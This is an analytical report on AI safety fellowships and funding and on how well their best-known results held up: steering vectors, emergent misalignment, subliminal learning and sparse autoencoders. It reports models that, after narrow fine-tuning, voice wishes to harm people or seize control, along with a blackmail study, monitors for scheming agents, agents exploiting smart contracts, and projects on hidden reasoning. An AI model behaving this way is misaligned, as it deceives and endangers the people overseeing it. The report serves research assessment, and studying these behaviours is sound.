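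One of the outgoing managers explained the decision in *Closing the LTFF*. The managers had other work they thought more valuable, and many of the grants this manager liked best, including grants to individuals, created legal risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that hosted the fund. Over time, the manager had begun to avoid proposals that would be hard for the charity to handle. This puts independent researchers at a disadvantage, because an organisation that already has accounts and a payroll is easier to pay.

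Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, accepts applications from individuals at any time and expects most grants to be below $150,000. But it started with only about $1 million. By 1 November it had not published any grants, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

BlueDot, a training organisation, has taken over much of the small-grant funding. By the same date, it had made 1,181 "rapid grants" averaging about $3,000, and it took five days on average to decide on them. It had also made 95 grants averaging about $59,000 to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) closed its scheme for career changers in September and now sends those applicants to BlueDot.

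Researchers post public proposals on Manifund. Donors fund them directly or give budgets to "regrantors", who choose what to fund. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. Researchers have sometimes done a lot with small grants. In July 2023, two regrantors gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, who had been doing independent research for six months, and $2,500 to Neuronpedia, which had never received funding before. Bloom used the money to work for another six months and released SAELens during that time. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. His grant came to about $4,200 a month, less than any of the fellowship stipends in the table, and he had no separate compute budget.

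These cases come from *Regranting in 2026*, a fundraising post in which Manifund picked some of its best results, so they don't show how a typical grant turns out. The post also values a $143,000 grant to the small team Timaeus at $7.6 million, because Timaeus later merged with Resolution, an organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient. This treats a later grant like a rise in a company's share price. The later grant shows that a larger funder was impressed, which is some evidence of promise, but it doesn't measure the research itself.

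Such money is as hard to get as a fellowship. When the new platform grantmaking.ai distributed $1 million in the summer of 2026, it funded 33 of 581 applications, or 5.7%, the same share of applicants that MATS accepts. Applicants also have to approach funders one by one, often filling in five slightly different forms, according to *We're building grantmaking.ai*. Each funder may hesitate because it can't tell whether another has already paid.

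### Companies' credits and shared processors

Several companies offer outside researchers compute instead of cash. OpenAI and Anthropic have run programs that give API credits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's model-training service, to people doing safety research on open-weight models. That is twice what Bloom received, but the credits can't cover living costs. Mercor, which sells data for training AI, has committed $5 million for research costs and for the time of experts on its platform. It pays the researcher's institution, which excludes most people without one.

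The largest pledge came from Nvidia, which in October 2026 promised compute "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Figures like this are hard to compare with cash because a company can value its credits at the price it charges customers, while providing them may cost it much less, especially if the processors would otherwise have been idle.

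The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, has instead given researchers free time on its own cluster of processors. Users don't have to keep track of cloud costs, but they share the machines with the other admitted researchers.

### Dependence on a few donors

The papers in the conference tracker contain 120 acknowledgements of Open Philanthropy, 10 of the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 of the Future of Life Institute. These counts may understate the role of large funders, because a fellow may thank the programme that paid her stipend but not the programme's funder.

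Manifund lists about $566 million in AI safety giving for 2025, of which Coefficient accounts for $409 million, or 72%. The forecasts for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, with $1 billion from Coefficient, which would reduce its share to 54%. These percentages are rough because some donations appear twice, several entries are guesses, and Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general.

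The funders also share donors. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient's money. Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round for 2026, and he tentatively pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new system for pooling donations. BlueDot has a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient. If Coefficient rejects a researcher's proposal, different people will assess it at these other organisations. But if Moskovitz lost interest in the field, most of her alternatives would shrink at the same time.

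Independent researchers are particularly vulnerable when a funder changes its mind, since they may have no other income. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund publicly withdrew a grant recommendation for one researcher because of public statements that it found objectionable. It had already paid an earlier, smaller grant, but the researcher lost the rest. A university employee in the same position would probably still have had a salary.

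### How credits influence the choice of research

A researcher can use $18,000 in cash to rent processors, buy access to a closed model or pay someone to label data, but she can spend $18,000 in credits only on what the provider sells. OpenAI's fellows receive API credits, so they have a reason to choose behavioural experiments over interpretability unless the company's "other resources" include processors. They also have a reason to test OpenAI's models, since they would need other funding to compare them with Claude or Gemini.

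Providers often suggest topics too. Thinking Machines released open-weight models shortly before it announced its grants, and the first direction on its list is making open models safer to release. This is a worthwhile subject, and the company accepts proposals on others, but an applicant would be sensible to choose a topic from the list.

Expiry dates affect when people run experiments and which ones they run. A MATS fellow might save most of her 6,000 processor hours until she finishes her research plan, about halfway through the program. If she couldn't carry the hours over, she would have to keep about seven processors busy for the last five weeks to use them up. Launching a large batch of similar runs would use up the hours more easily than spending a week reading transcripts to find out why the first run gave a strange result. Extensions reduce this pressure at MATS, but people with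 one-off credits don't get them.

Paying by milestone, as the Alignment Project does, has a related drawback. A researcher who discovers in the second month that her question was badly framed has to explain the missed milestone before she gets paid, so she may prefer to finish the less useful project she promised.

Terms of use matter most in research on dangerous behaviour. Providers generally forbid customers to extract harmful content or to train competing models on a model's answers. Safety researchers may need to do either, for example to test whether a filter works or whether unwanted behaviour passes from one model to another. Their requests can look just like an attack, and if the provider suspends their account, the project stops. Researchers can ask for written permission in advance, but doing so reveals to the company what they are looking for.

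A sponsor that reviews papers before publication can also influence research without rejecting any. A two-month review can make a fellow miss a conference deadline, and she may soften a criticism to avoid an argument. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states in its announcement whether it reviews fellows' papers before publication. Some funders, such as the Foresight Institute, instead require recipients to make all funded work open-source. The institute's grants for AI safety and science range from $30,000 to $100,000.

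### Companies that fund their own critics

OpenAI announced its fellowship on 6 April 2026, a few hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation into its treatment of safety. The magazine reported that the company had dissolved two teams, one for aligning highly capable AI and one for assessing readiness for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) pointed out that the programme sends outsiders to work on safety "at arm's length" and does not rebuild the internal teams. That is a stronger criticism than the timing, because fellows without access to internal systems cannot replace staff who could examine a model before its release. The timing is weak evidence that the fellowship was a response to the article, since arranging mentors, offices and an application process takes more than a few hours.

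There is good evidence, though, that companies will pay for research that reflects badly on their own models, such as the blackmail study by Anthropic's fellows. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, ran a fund that gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees. One grantee, Apollo Research, was to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, according to the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund has announced no new grants in 2026 and appears to be winding down.

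Giving through a public body can limit a company's influence over the research it pays for. OpenAI says that its contribution to the Alignment Project did not affect which projects were selected and only allowed the UK AI Security Institute to fund more of those it had already vetted. This is believable because OpenAI joined after the applications were in. However, the institute allows each funder in the coalition to score full applications by its own criteria. Anthropic had been a member since the launch, so it could have influenced which proposals succeeded.

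All of these examples concern the behaviour of models. A company has a commercial reason to find out whether its model might blackmail someone, so that it can try to fix the problem before a customer discovers it. It has much less reason to pay for a study of whether it broke a safety commitment or released a model too early. None of the fellowship projects that Anthropic highlights addresses such a question. This may only reflect the programme's technical focus, but it means the critical work companies have funded is weak evidence that they would tolerate criticism of their own decisions.

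Outsiders can get results without a company's money. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to support mass violence, even though it refused direct requests to endorse it. According to Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, Google then developed its own tests and reduced Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge also describes a $500,000 grant for FAR.AI's further work.

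Funding independent of AI companies is becoming harder to identify. The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth consists largely of a stake in OpenAI, is expected to give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026, more than any funder except Coefficient. It has no application process for this work and had not published a list of grantees by November. Many people in the field also expect large donations from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose wealth depends on the value of those companies. A few funders have tried to avoid these ties. The Astralis Foundation accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, and Coefficient says that by default it gives away its stakes in AI companies so that it doesn't profit from the policies it supports.

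Researchers could measure how company support affects findings by comparing company-funded and independently funded studies of the same models, as medical researchers have done for drug trials. Every paper would need to disclose credits and early access as well as cash, because a researcher who received no money from a company may still have depended on it for her entire experiment.

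## The quality of the work

Publication counts show how much these researchers produce, but a published result can still be wrong or trivial. Research is most valuable when its main claim is true and relevant to an important problem, and when others can build on it. Each available measure captures only part of this.

### What the measures capture

Conference reviewers judge whether a paper is new, clear and convincing. They rarely rerun the experiments, so acceptance is better evidence that a result is interesting than that it is correct. Citations measure attention, including attention from critics. They also build up over years, which is why the mean citation count for MATS's fifth cohort is about twenty times that for its ninth. A prize shows that a committee admired a paper when it was new, often before anyone else had tested its claims.

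Adoption by a company is stronger evidence of quality, because the company suffers if the method fails. One Anthropic fellow developed a method that needs only a handful of example attacks to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Anthropic calls this work a key component of its safeguards for models at ASL-3, one of its stricter safety levels. But Anthropic also paid for the research and is the only source for how much it relies on the method.

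Replication is the most direct test of whether a result is correct, although it can't show whether the result matters. Some work, such as forecasting, can't be replicated. Two MATS fellows helped to write the AI Futures Model, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast when AI will reach superhuman abilities. They updated the models behind an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, and acknowledge that such forecasts require a lot of guesswork. Readers can examine the assumptions now but will have to wait years to find out how accurate the forecasts were.

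### Research-plan scores

MATS has tried to measure quality while projects are still under way. Each fellow writes a research plan during the programme, and reviewers grade it. If good plans led to good research, these grades would help MATS spot weak projects early and decide which projects deserved more time.

MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* tests this for three cohorts. SRP and FRP stand for "Scholar Research Plan" and "Final Research Plan". It uses rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures put fellows in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The confidence intervals in the table are estimated from the sample sizes.

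| Cohort | Fellows with mentor ratings | Correlation with mentors' ratings | 95% confidence interval | Correlation with having published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 72 | 0.23 | 0.00 to 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Eighth | 98 | 0.11 | −0.09 to 0.30 | −0.03 |
| Ninth | 86 | 0.06 | −0.15 to 0.27 | 0.04 |

Across all cohorts combined, the correlation between the ratings of fellows' plans and mentors' ratings is about 0.13, barely distinguishable from zero. At that level, a fellow whose plan is in the top half has about a 54% chance of being in the top half of mentors' ratings, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. MATS describes the correlation as decreasing over time, but samples this small could easily produce the same pattern by chance.

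The scores were no better at predicting publication, with correlations with the number of papers also between −0.04 and 0.04. The ninth cohort adds little evidence because its fellows had had little time to publish, but fellows in the other two cohorts had had longer.

The reviewers may have judged well despite these results. They graded the ninth cohort's plans partly on how much the research might reduce risks from AI, which a mentor may not consider when rating how well a fellow carries it out. An ambitious project may also deserve a high grade and still fail. But nothing in MATS's data confirms that the grades measure importance, since neither mentors' ratings nor publications measure it well.

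MATS concludes that the plans are worth keeping because they make fellows think their projects through, but that mentors' ratings are a better sign of how a fellow is doing. Ending a project because of a low grade would be unwise. MATS lets most fellows stay for the extension, which is sensible when early judgements are this unreliable.

### How often papers cite an independent check

Checking research after it is done matters more if nobody can reliably recognise good research in advance. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) looked for evidence of such checks in a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Four were about training models from human feedback, three about safety testing, two about interpretability and one about robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

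Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and only one met the study's standard for openness about code and data.

Ten papers are a very small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the share citing an independent check runs from 0 to 28%, and Navaie coded the papers alone. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and a second coder, is under way.

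A more basic problem is that the measure counts only replications the paper itself cites, and other researchers usually start one only after the paper comes out. A result that five teams later confirmed would still count as unchecked. The pilot therefore shows that authors rarely arrange an outside check before publishing, but not how often checks happen later.

It also can't show that the pipeline's work is worse than anyone else's, because it covers the whole field and doesn't separate fellowship papers from others. In a separate audit, Navaie scored eight influential papers, including those that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT and GPT-4. The two on safety testing, one of them the GPT-4 report, scored zero for both transparency and independent verification, so large companies evidently publish important work without outside checks too.

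Three of the pipeline's best-known results have since had several independent checks.

### Contrastive activation addition

According to MATS, Nina Panickssery began work on contrastive activation addition in its summer 2023 cohort, under Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. The title page of the resulting paper lists its six authors under Anthropic, Harvard, the University of Göttingen and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, not MATS.

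The method changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, started with multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model consents to a change in the way it speaks. They ran each question twice, ending once with the letter for "yes" and once with the letter for "no", and recorded one layer's internal activity at that letter. The average difference is the steering vector:

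*v* = average of (*a*⁺ − *a*⁻)

steered activity = *a* + *λv*

Here *a*⁺ is the activity with the answer that shows the behaviour, and *a*⁻ is the activity with the opposite answer. Averaging over hundreds of questions should cancel out everything except the behaviour. The researchers then add the vector while the model writes its reply. A positive *λ* should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one weaken it. When they asked a Llama 2 model whether people should eat only dessert, adding a sycophancy vector made it call this a great idea, and subtracting the vector made it warn about sugar and fat.

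They tested seven behaviours, each on 50 questions that they had not used to build the vector. The table gives the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
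| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Six behaviours increased when their vectors were added and decreased when they were subtracted. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly reduced sycophancy, although the authors wrote that the method worked consistently for every behaviour. They found little effect on a test of general knowledge. Making a vector took less than five minutes on one processor.

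The conference version, by Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, and an award for work on ethics, bias and fairness. Panickssery was publishing as Nina Rimsky at the time.

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024), released a month before the conference, reported a much broader test. It covered 40 datasets and two models, and measured the vector's effect on each question separately. In several datasets, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions. An average can hide this. For example, a vector that raises a model's score by 3 points on 60% of questions and lowers it by 2 on the rest still raises the average by 1.

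The effect also depended on irrelevant details, such as whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels. Vectors that worked with one prompt usually worked with others, but less well.

Later studies reached similar conclusions. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested the method on 36 datasets and cited several other studies that had found steering unreliable or even counterproductive. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) cited evidence that steering can reduce accuracy and output quality, so the original finding that it does little harm to the model's abilities doesn't always hold. But this study also built on the method, three years after Panickssery's fellowship. Contrastive activation addition has been very useful to other researchers, but it is less reliable than the prize-winning paper suggested.

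Most of the researchers who ran the 2024 test worked at University College London. One of them, Daniel Tan, later became a MATS fellow and worked on emergent misalignment.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and six co-authors reported that they had trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and that it then behaved badly on unrelated subjects, sometimes expressing a wish to harm people or take over the world. The effect, which the researchers called emergent misalignment, didn't appear in a second copy trained on secure code.

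Training programmes and a small nonprofit both contributed to the paper. Betley, a former software developer, had been through ARENA and the Astra Fellowship, according to MATS. He works at Truthful AI, a small nonprofit run by the paper's senior author, Owain Evans, who has mentored more than 30 junior researchers through MATS and other programmes.

The size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions picked because their answers were interesting, but 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. The 6% figure is the better estimate of how often the behaviour occurs, and it is still worrying for a model trained only on code.

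Edward Turner and Anna Soligo, both MATS fellows, soon followed up with colleagues, using smaller open models and replacing the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. They produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, according to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). They even caused it with one of the smallest changes a common training method allows. A year later, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reused their 7,049 pairs of good and bad medical answers.

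Companies also studied the effect. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) traced it to an internal feature that represents a misaligned persona. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found other features that became less active in the misaligned models. Increasing the activity of some of these made the models behave better.

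The broadest check gave less support to the idea that this happens to models in general. Schreiber and Goldstein, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, reproduced the result in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, running each experiment twice. They asked each model to complete 240 sentences that did not hint at a harmful answer, such as one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and a Qwen model (235 billion) became significantly more misaligned both times. Three others did so once, and seven never did.

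The training data probably explain much of the apparent conflict between this and the fellows' results on small models. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study in which a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters showed no misalignment after training on insecure code and about 42% after training on medical data. The fellows had chosen data that produced the effect more strongly.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of it after 8 of the 40 training steps, with no detectable misalignment. Stopping training early could therefore prevent many cases of misalignment, at least when developers know what to test for.

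Two later papers give further reasons for caution. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a difference in the length of the training answers explained much of why a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once. When the researchers removed that difference, the models could again become misaligned repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models and found large differences in their susceptibility to misalignment. Two of them lost more than five percentage points on ability tests, so some of their bad answers may reflect lost competence rather than bad intentions.

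The central finding, that narrow training can cause broad misalignment, has held up well. Researchers have had to revise their views of how common the effect is, which models it affects and how easily it can be reversed.

### Subliminal learning

Anthropic's list of its fellows' projects includes a paper on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's preferences from unrelated data. Betley and Evans co-wrote this paper too, which first appeared in July 2025 and was published in *Nature* in 2026.

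van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment at the University of Zurich. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue 30,000 sequences of numbers. After removing badly formatted answers, they trained a student on 10,000 of the rest. A control student learned from a teacher with no such instruction. Neither student ever saw the animal's name in training.

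The main result held for Qwen and Gemma models, and the effect was sometimes very large. When the teacher favoured Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him as its favourite politician about 78% of the time, compared with 0.06% for the control. But a Ministral model showed almost no effect, and some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal. Using chess moves instead of numbers generally weakened the effect.

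They could not repeat the original experiments on OpenAI's models because the company no longer offers fine-tuning for them.

A separate study at the University of Chicago weakened the result more. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, examined the training method. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original parameters alone and learns a small addition to them:

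*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

*W*₀ is one of the model's original matrices, *B* and *A* are much smaller ones, and *α* controls the size of the change. The rank *r* limits how complex the change can be. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means learning roughly 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The original open-model experiments used rank 8. Nief and colleagues varied the rank and found that the effect first grew and then shrank as the rank increased. A preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters instead.

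It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The table shows how often rank-32 students of a Qwen teacher with a preference for wolves named wolves. The untrained model named them 8.9% of the time.

| System prompt in training | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen..." | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
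| "You are ChatGPT..." | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

The preference was strong only when the student had the same named identity in training and testing. A hidden trait that disappears when one line of instructions changes is a less reliable way to pass on misalignment than the original paper suggested. It might also be harder to find, since a tester using the wrong prompt would see nothing unusual.

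Their evidence doesn't fully support their title. They mostly studied favourite animals in two small open models and did not test whether misalignment passes from teacher to student in the same way. The original authors found stronger and more consistent effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are secret. An effect that needs LoRA could still matter in practice, because many companies and researchers use LoRA. The Zurich study can't settle the question, because it used rank 8 throughout.

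Subliminal learning is the clearest documented case of a pipeline result that later work weakened. The effect is real, but in a narrower range of conditions than its first readers would have assumed. Neither of the later studies gives a reason to withdraw the result.

### Whether short programmes reduce rigour

Critics often say that short fellowships reward quick, publishable results. Fellows need something to show employers after three or four months, so they may skip tedious checks, exaggerate their findings and abandon their code when they start their next job.

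The three cases partly support this. Each original paper left out a test that later revealed an important limit, and some of these tests would have been cheap. For example, repeating the subliminal learning experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, for five animals, eight LoRA ranks and six sets of teacher data, would take 240 runs. If each training example has 100 tokens and the student goes through the data ten times, these runs would need about 140 hours on an H100. At $3 an hour, that is $420, about 2% of a MATS fellow's compute budget in autumn 2026. The main obstacles for a fellow would have been finding the time and knowing which settings to vary.

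Another project's headline figure can give the wrong impression. Fellows from MATS and Anthropic tested whether AI agents could steal money by exploiting faults in smart contracts, programs that control cryptocurrency. The $4.6 million in Anthropic's summary came from contracts that real attackers had already exploited. In simulations on 2,849 recent contracts with no known faults, agents found exploits worth $3,694, and running GPT-5 to find them cost $3,476. The conclusion that such attacks can be profitable was technically correct, but it was based on a profit of $218.

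The evidence on code is more encouraging. The Zurich team found the subliminal learning code well documented and could run it with few changes more than a year later. Other researchers still use the MATS fellows' medical dataset, and SAELens has continued beyond the small grant that paid for its early development. But these are well-known successes, and nobody has reported trying to run the code from a random sample of fellowship papers, although AI agents could now do much of that work cheaply.

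Defenders of fellowships reply that research often continues after the main programme. Most MATS fellows go on to the extension phase, and some later get grants. Contrastive activation addition benefited from extra time. Panickssery started in the summer of 2023, the first version of the paper came out in December, and the conference version followed in August 2024.

Extra time helps, but it doesn't remove the incentive to publish. A fellow with six more months and no permanent job may gain more from a second paper than from testing the first one more thoroughly. Extension fellows at MATS publish more often, but that doesn't show that their results are more reliable. Follow-on grants also usually pay for new work, and they have become harder for individuals to get since the Long-Term Future Fund closed.

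The most informative checks also came late. The broad test of steering vectors appeared about 7 months after the original preprint, the Chicago study of subliminal learning after 11 months, and Schreiber and Goldstein's study of emergent misalignment after 15. By then, many fellows would have finished their fellowships, even with a long extension. A small team with permanent staff, such as Truthful AI, can more easily answer criticism and maintain its code.

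Programmes could do more to encourage replication as a fellowship project. It suits a short programme because the research question is already chosen, the fellow learns a method in detail, and a failure to reproduce the result is still worth publishing. Two fellows could also try to refute each other's main results before either submits a paper. Programmes would have to give fellows credit for this work when deciding on extensions and writing references, or few would choose it over a project of their own.

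### Comparing the pipeline with universities and companies

No published study appears to compare the quality of papers from the pipeline with that of papers from universities and AI companies. The three cases can't replace such a study, because they are among the pipeline's most famous papers and other researchers tested them for that reason. Other researchers probably never test most fellowship papers, so errors in those papers are more likely to go unnoticed.

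Citations and acceptance rates would be a poor way to compare the quality of the work. A company's paper attracts attention partly because of the company's name, and a fellow with a well-known mentor gets some of the same advantage. Many of the strongest papers also have authors from all three groups.

A better study would match papers by topic, year and conference, hide the authors' names, and have outside researchers rerun each paper's main experiment and repeat it on a second model. If 30% of one group's results failed and 10% of another's did, the study would need about 60 papers from each group to detect the difference reliably. MATS led only 48 papers in the conference tracker, so the study would have to include several programmes.

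## Duplicated work and crowded topics

Several hundred fellows now choose projects every year, many of them with the same mentors and tools, so some of their work is bound to overlap with someone else's. People in the field use "duplication" to mean at least four different things, only some of which waste effort.

| Type | Example | What the extra work adds |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing repetition | A year later, another fellow runs nearly the same experiment because she never came across the first | Very little, unless someone notices and compares the two |
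| Simultaneous discovery | Two teams do the work at the same time and publish weeks apart | Good evidence that the result is right, since neither team copied the other |
| Deliberate replication | Someone reads the paper and repeats the experiment on a Qwen model | A test of whether the result is correct and how widely it holds |
| Small variations | Ten teams each change one detail of the probe and report slightly better accuracy | A better method if someone compares all ten fairly, and otherwise ten claims that nobody can rank |

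The clearest waste occurs when a fellow unknowingly repeats existing work. This takes months of her time and much of her compute budget, and the field gains little except her training. Deliberate replication, by contrast, is rare enough that most people would welcome more of it.

A topic can also be too crowded even if no team repeats another's work. If each team has a chance *p* of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of *n* independent teams solves it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 30%, two teams have a 51% chance, three have 66% and four have 76%. The fourth team adds 10 percentage points, but it would have added 30 on an untouched problem of the same difficulty. The crowded problem is therefore the better choice for that team only if it matters about three times as much. Teams that share a mentor and a method also tend to fail for the same reasons, which makes the fourth team's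 contribution even smaller.

### Which topics are crowded

In the conference tracker, 657 of the 2,328 safety papers (28%) are about interpretability. The four largest topics, which also include alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming (286), make up 73% of the total. The compilers found only nine papers on AI control, five on model organisms (models that researchers deliberately give a bad trait to study it) and two on AI welfare, which asks whether AI systems have interests that matter morally.

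These low counts don't prove that the topics are neglected. The compilers gave each paper a single topic, so a paper that builds a deceptive model may be counted only under scheming. A philosopher writing about AI welfare is also more likely to submit to a philosophy journal than to a machine-learning conference.

Lists of fellowship projects show what mentors want done, including work that may never reach a conference. Garg collected the projects and mentor streams that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp had made public, and labelled each by research theme. The entries aren't equivalent, because a MATS stream can host several fellows with different projects, while a SPAR entry is one project. SPAR is also large enough to dominate any combined total.

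SPAR's *Research Projects* lists 137 projects for spring 2026, each with topic tags. The table compares the first 53 with the conference papers. Projects can have several tags, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

| Topic | Conference papers, 2019–2026 | First 53 SPAR projects |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 6 (11%) |
| Policy and governance | 26 (1%) | 19 (36%) |
| AI control | 9 (0.4%) | 7 (13%) |
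| AI welfare | 2 (0.1%) | 4 (8%) |

Interpretability looks less dominant at SPAR partly because SPAR takes so many projects on policy, strategy and biosecurity. Without those, interpretability's share is about a fifth. But SPAR has four projects on AI welfare, while the three conferences accepted only two papers on it in eight years, so the low conference count probably does reflect where people publish.

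Some projects on the list also share more than a broad theme. Four, with mentors from Aether, Poseidon Research, MATS and Harvard, concern models whose written reasoning is unreadable or conceals something. In one, researchers would train a model to reason illegibly, and in another they would look inside models for hidden reasoning. The third is about whether a model that hides its reasoning is being deceptive or just following instructions, and the fourth is a search for steering vectors that control how transparent the reasoning is. The questions differ, but the four groups could easily end up building similar test sets.

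### Sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2026

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which split a model's internal activity into features, are the best-documented case of a crowded topic. Different researchers discovered the method at the same time, developed many variants of it and tested it rigorously, all within three years.

According to agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, two teams applied sparse autoencoders to language models in 2023. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, several of them independent researchers, released their paper in September, and Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic followed in October. The idea was already public, since Lee Sharkey, a co-author of the first paper, had helped to write an interim report on it in 2022. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point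 to a precedent from 2018. The overlap was still useful, because Cunningham's team studied small Pythia models and Anthropic studied a model with a single layer, and both found features that people could interpret.

Much of the work that followed changed one part of the same recipe. An SAE turns a model's activity *h* into a list of features *z*, then rebuilds *h* from them. Training minimises

loss = ‖*h* − (*b* + *Dz*)‖² + *λ* × (sum of the features' sizes)

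The first term is the reconstruction error, where *D* holds a direction for each feature and *b* is an offset. The second term pushes most features to zero, but it also shrinks the ones that should be active. For a single feature with true value *a*, the loss is (*a* − *z*)² + *λz*, which is lowest at *z* = *a* − *λ*/2. If *a* is 3 and *λ* is 1, the SAE gives 2.5.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI published three workarounds for this problem in 2024, and other groups kept adjusting the rule that decides which features are active.

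| Version | Who proposed it | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | Google DeepMind | Decides whether a feature is active separately from how strongly |
| TopK | OpenAI | Keeps the *k* largest features and sets the rest to zero |
| JumpReLU | Google DeepMind | Learns a threshold below which a feature counts as zero |
| BatchTopK | Bussmann, Leask and Nanda | Shares the budget of active features across many inputs, so that some can use more than others |
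| Top-AFA, AdaptiveK and Group Bias Adaptation | Three other groups | Use other rules for how many features should be active, or how often |

Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss these seven papers under the heading of allocating sparsity. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites three more that make the same kind of change, for a total of ten.

Some of the early comparisons were careful. DeepMind's gated version matched the original's reconstruction with half as many active features. Nanda (2024) reports in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* that Anthropic then tested OpenAI's TopK, confirmed an improvement of similar size and found no loss of interpretability. This deliberate replication by a competitor gave other researchers a reason to adopt TopK.

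Later comparisons were harder to interpret. BatchTopK reconstructed activity better than TopK, but its results against JumpReLU were mixed when researchers measured how much the reconstruction damaged Gemma 2's predictions. In an artificial test with 128 known features, TopK recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 at a time and 23.4% when it could use 50. Group Bias Adaptation recovered 100% if the researchers had allowed for the right range of feature frequencies and 3.9% if they hadn't. Because the results depend so much on the settings, a team can make its own version look best without being dishonest.

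### The critical results of 2025

Researchers also tested whether any version was useful, and these tests were more damaging. David Chanin, Joseph Bloom and colleagues described "absorption", in which a specific feature activates in place of a more general one. For example, a feature for words that begin with S might not activate on "snake" because a snake feature already covers it. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the model had not registered the first letter.

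Heap and colleagues applied the usual procedure to models with random parameters: a language model describes each SAE feature, and a test scores the description. Several of the scores were similar to those for trained models. agarriga thinks this is stronger evidence about the poor quality of automated descriptions than about SAEs. That is plausible, but many papers had used such scores as evidence that their SAEs worked.

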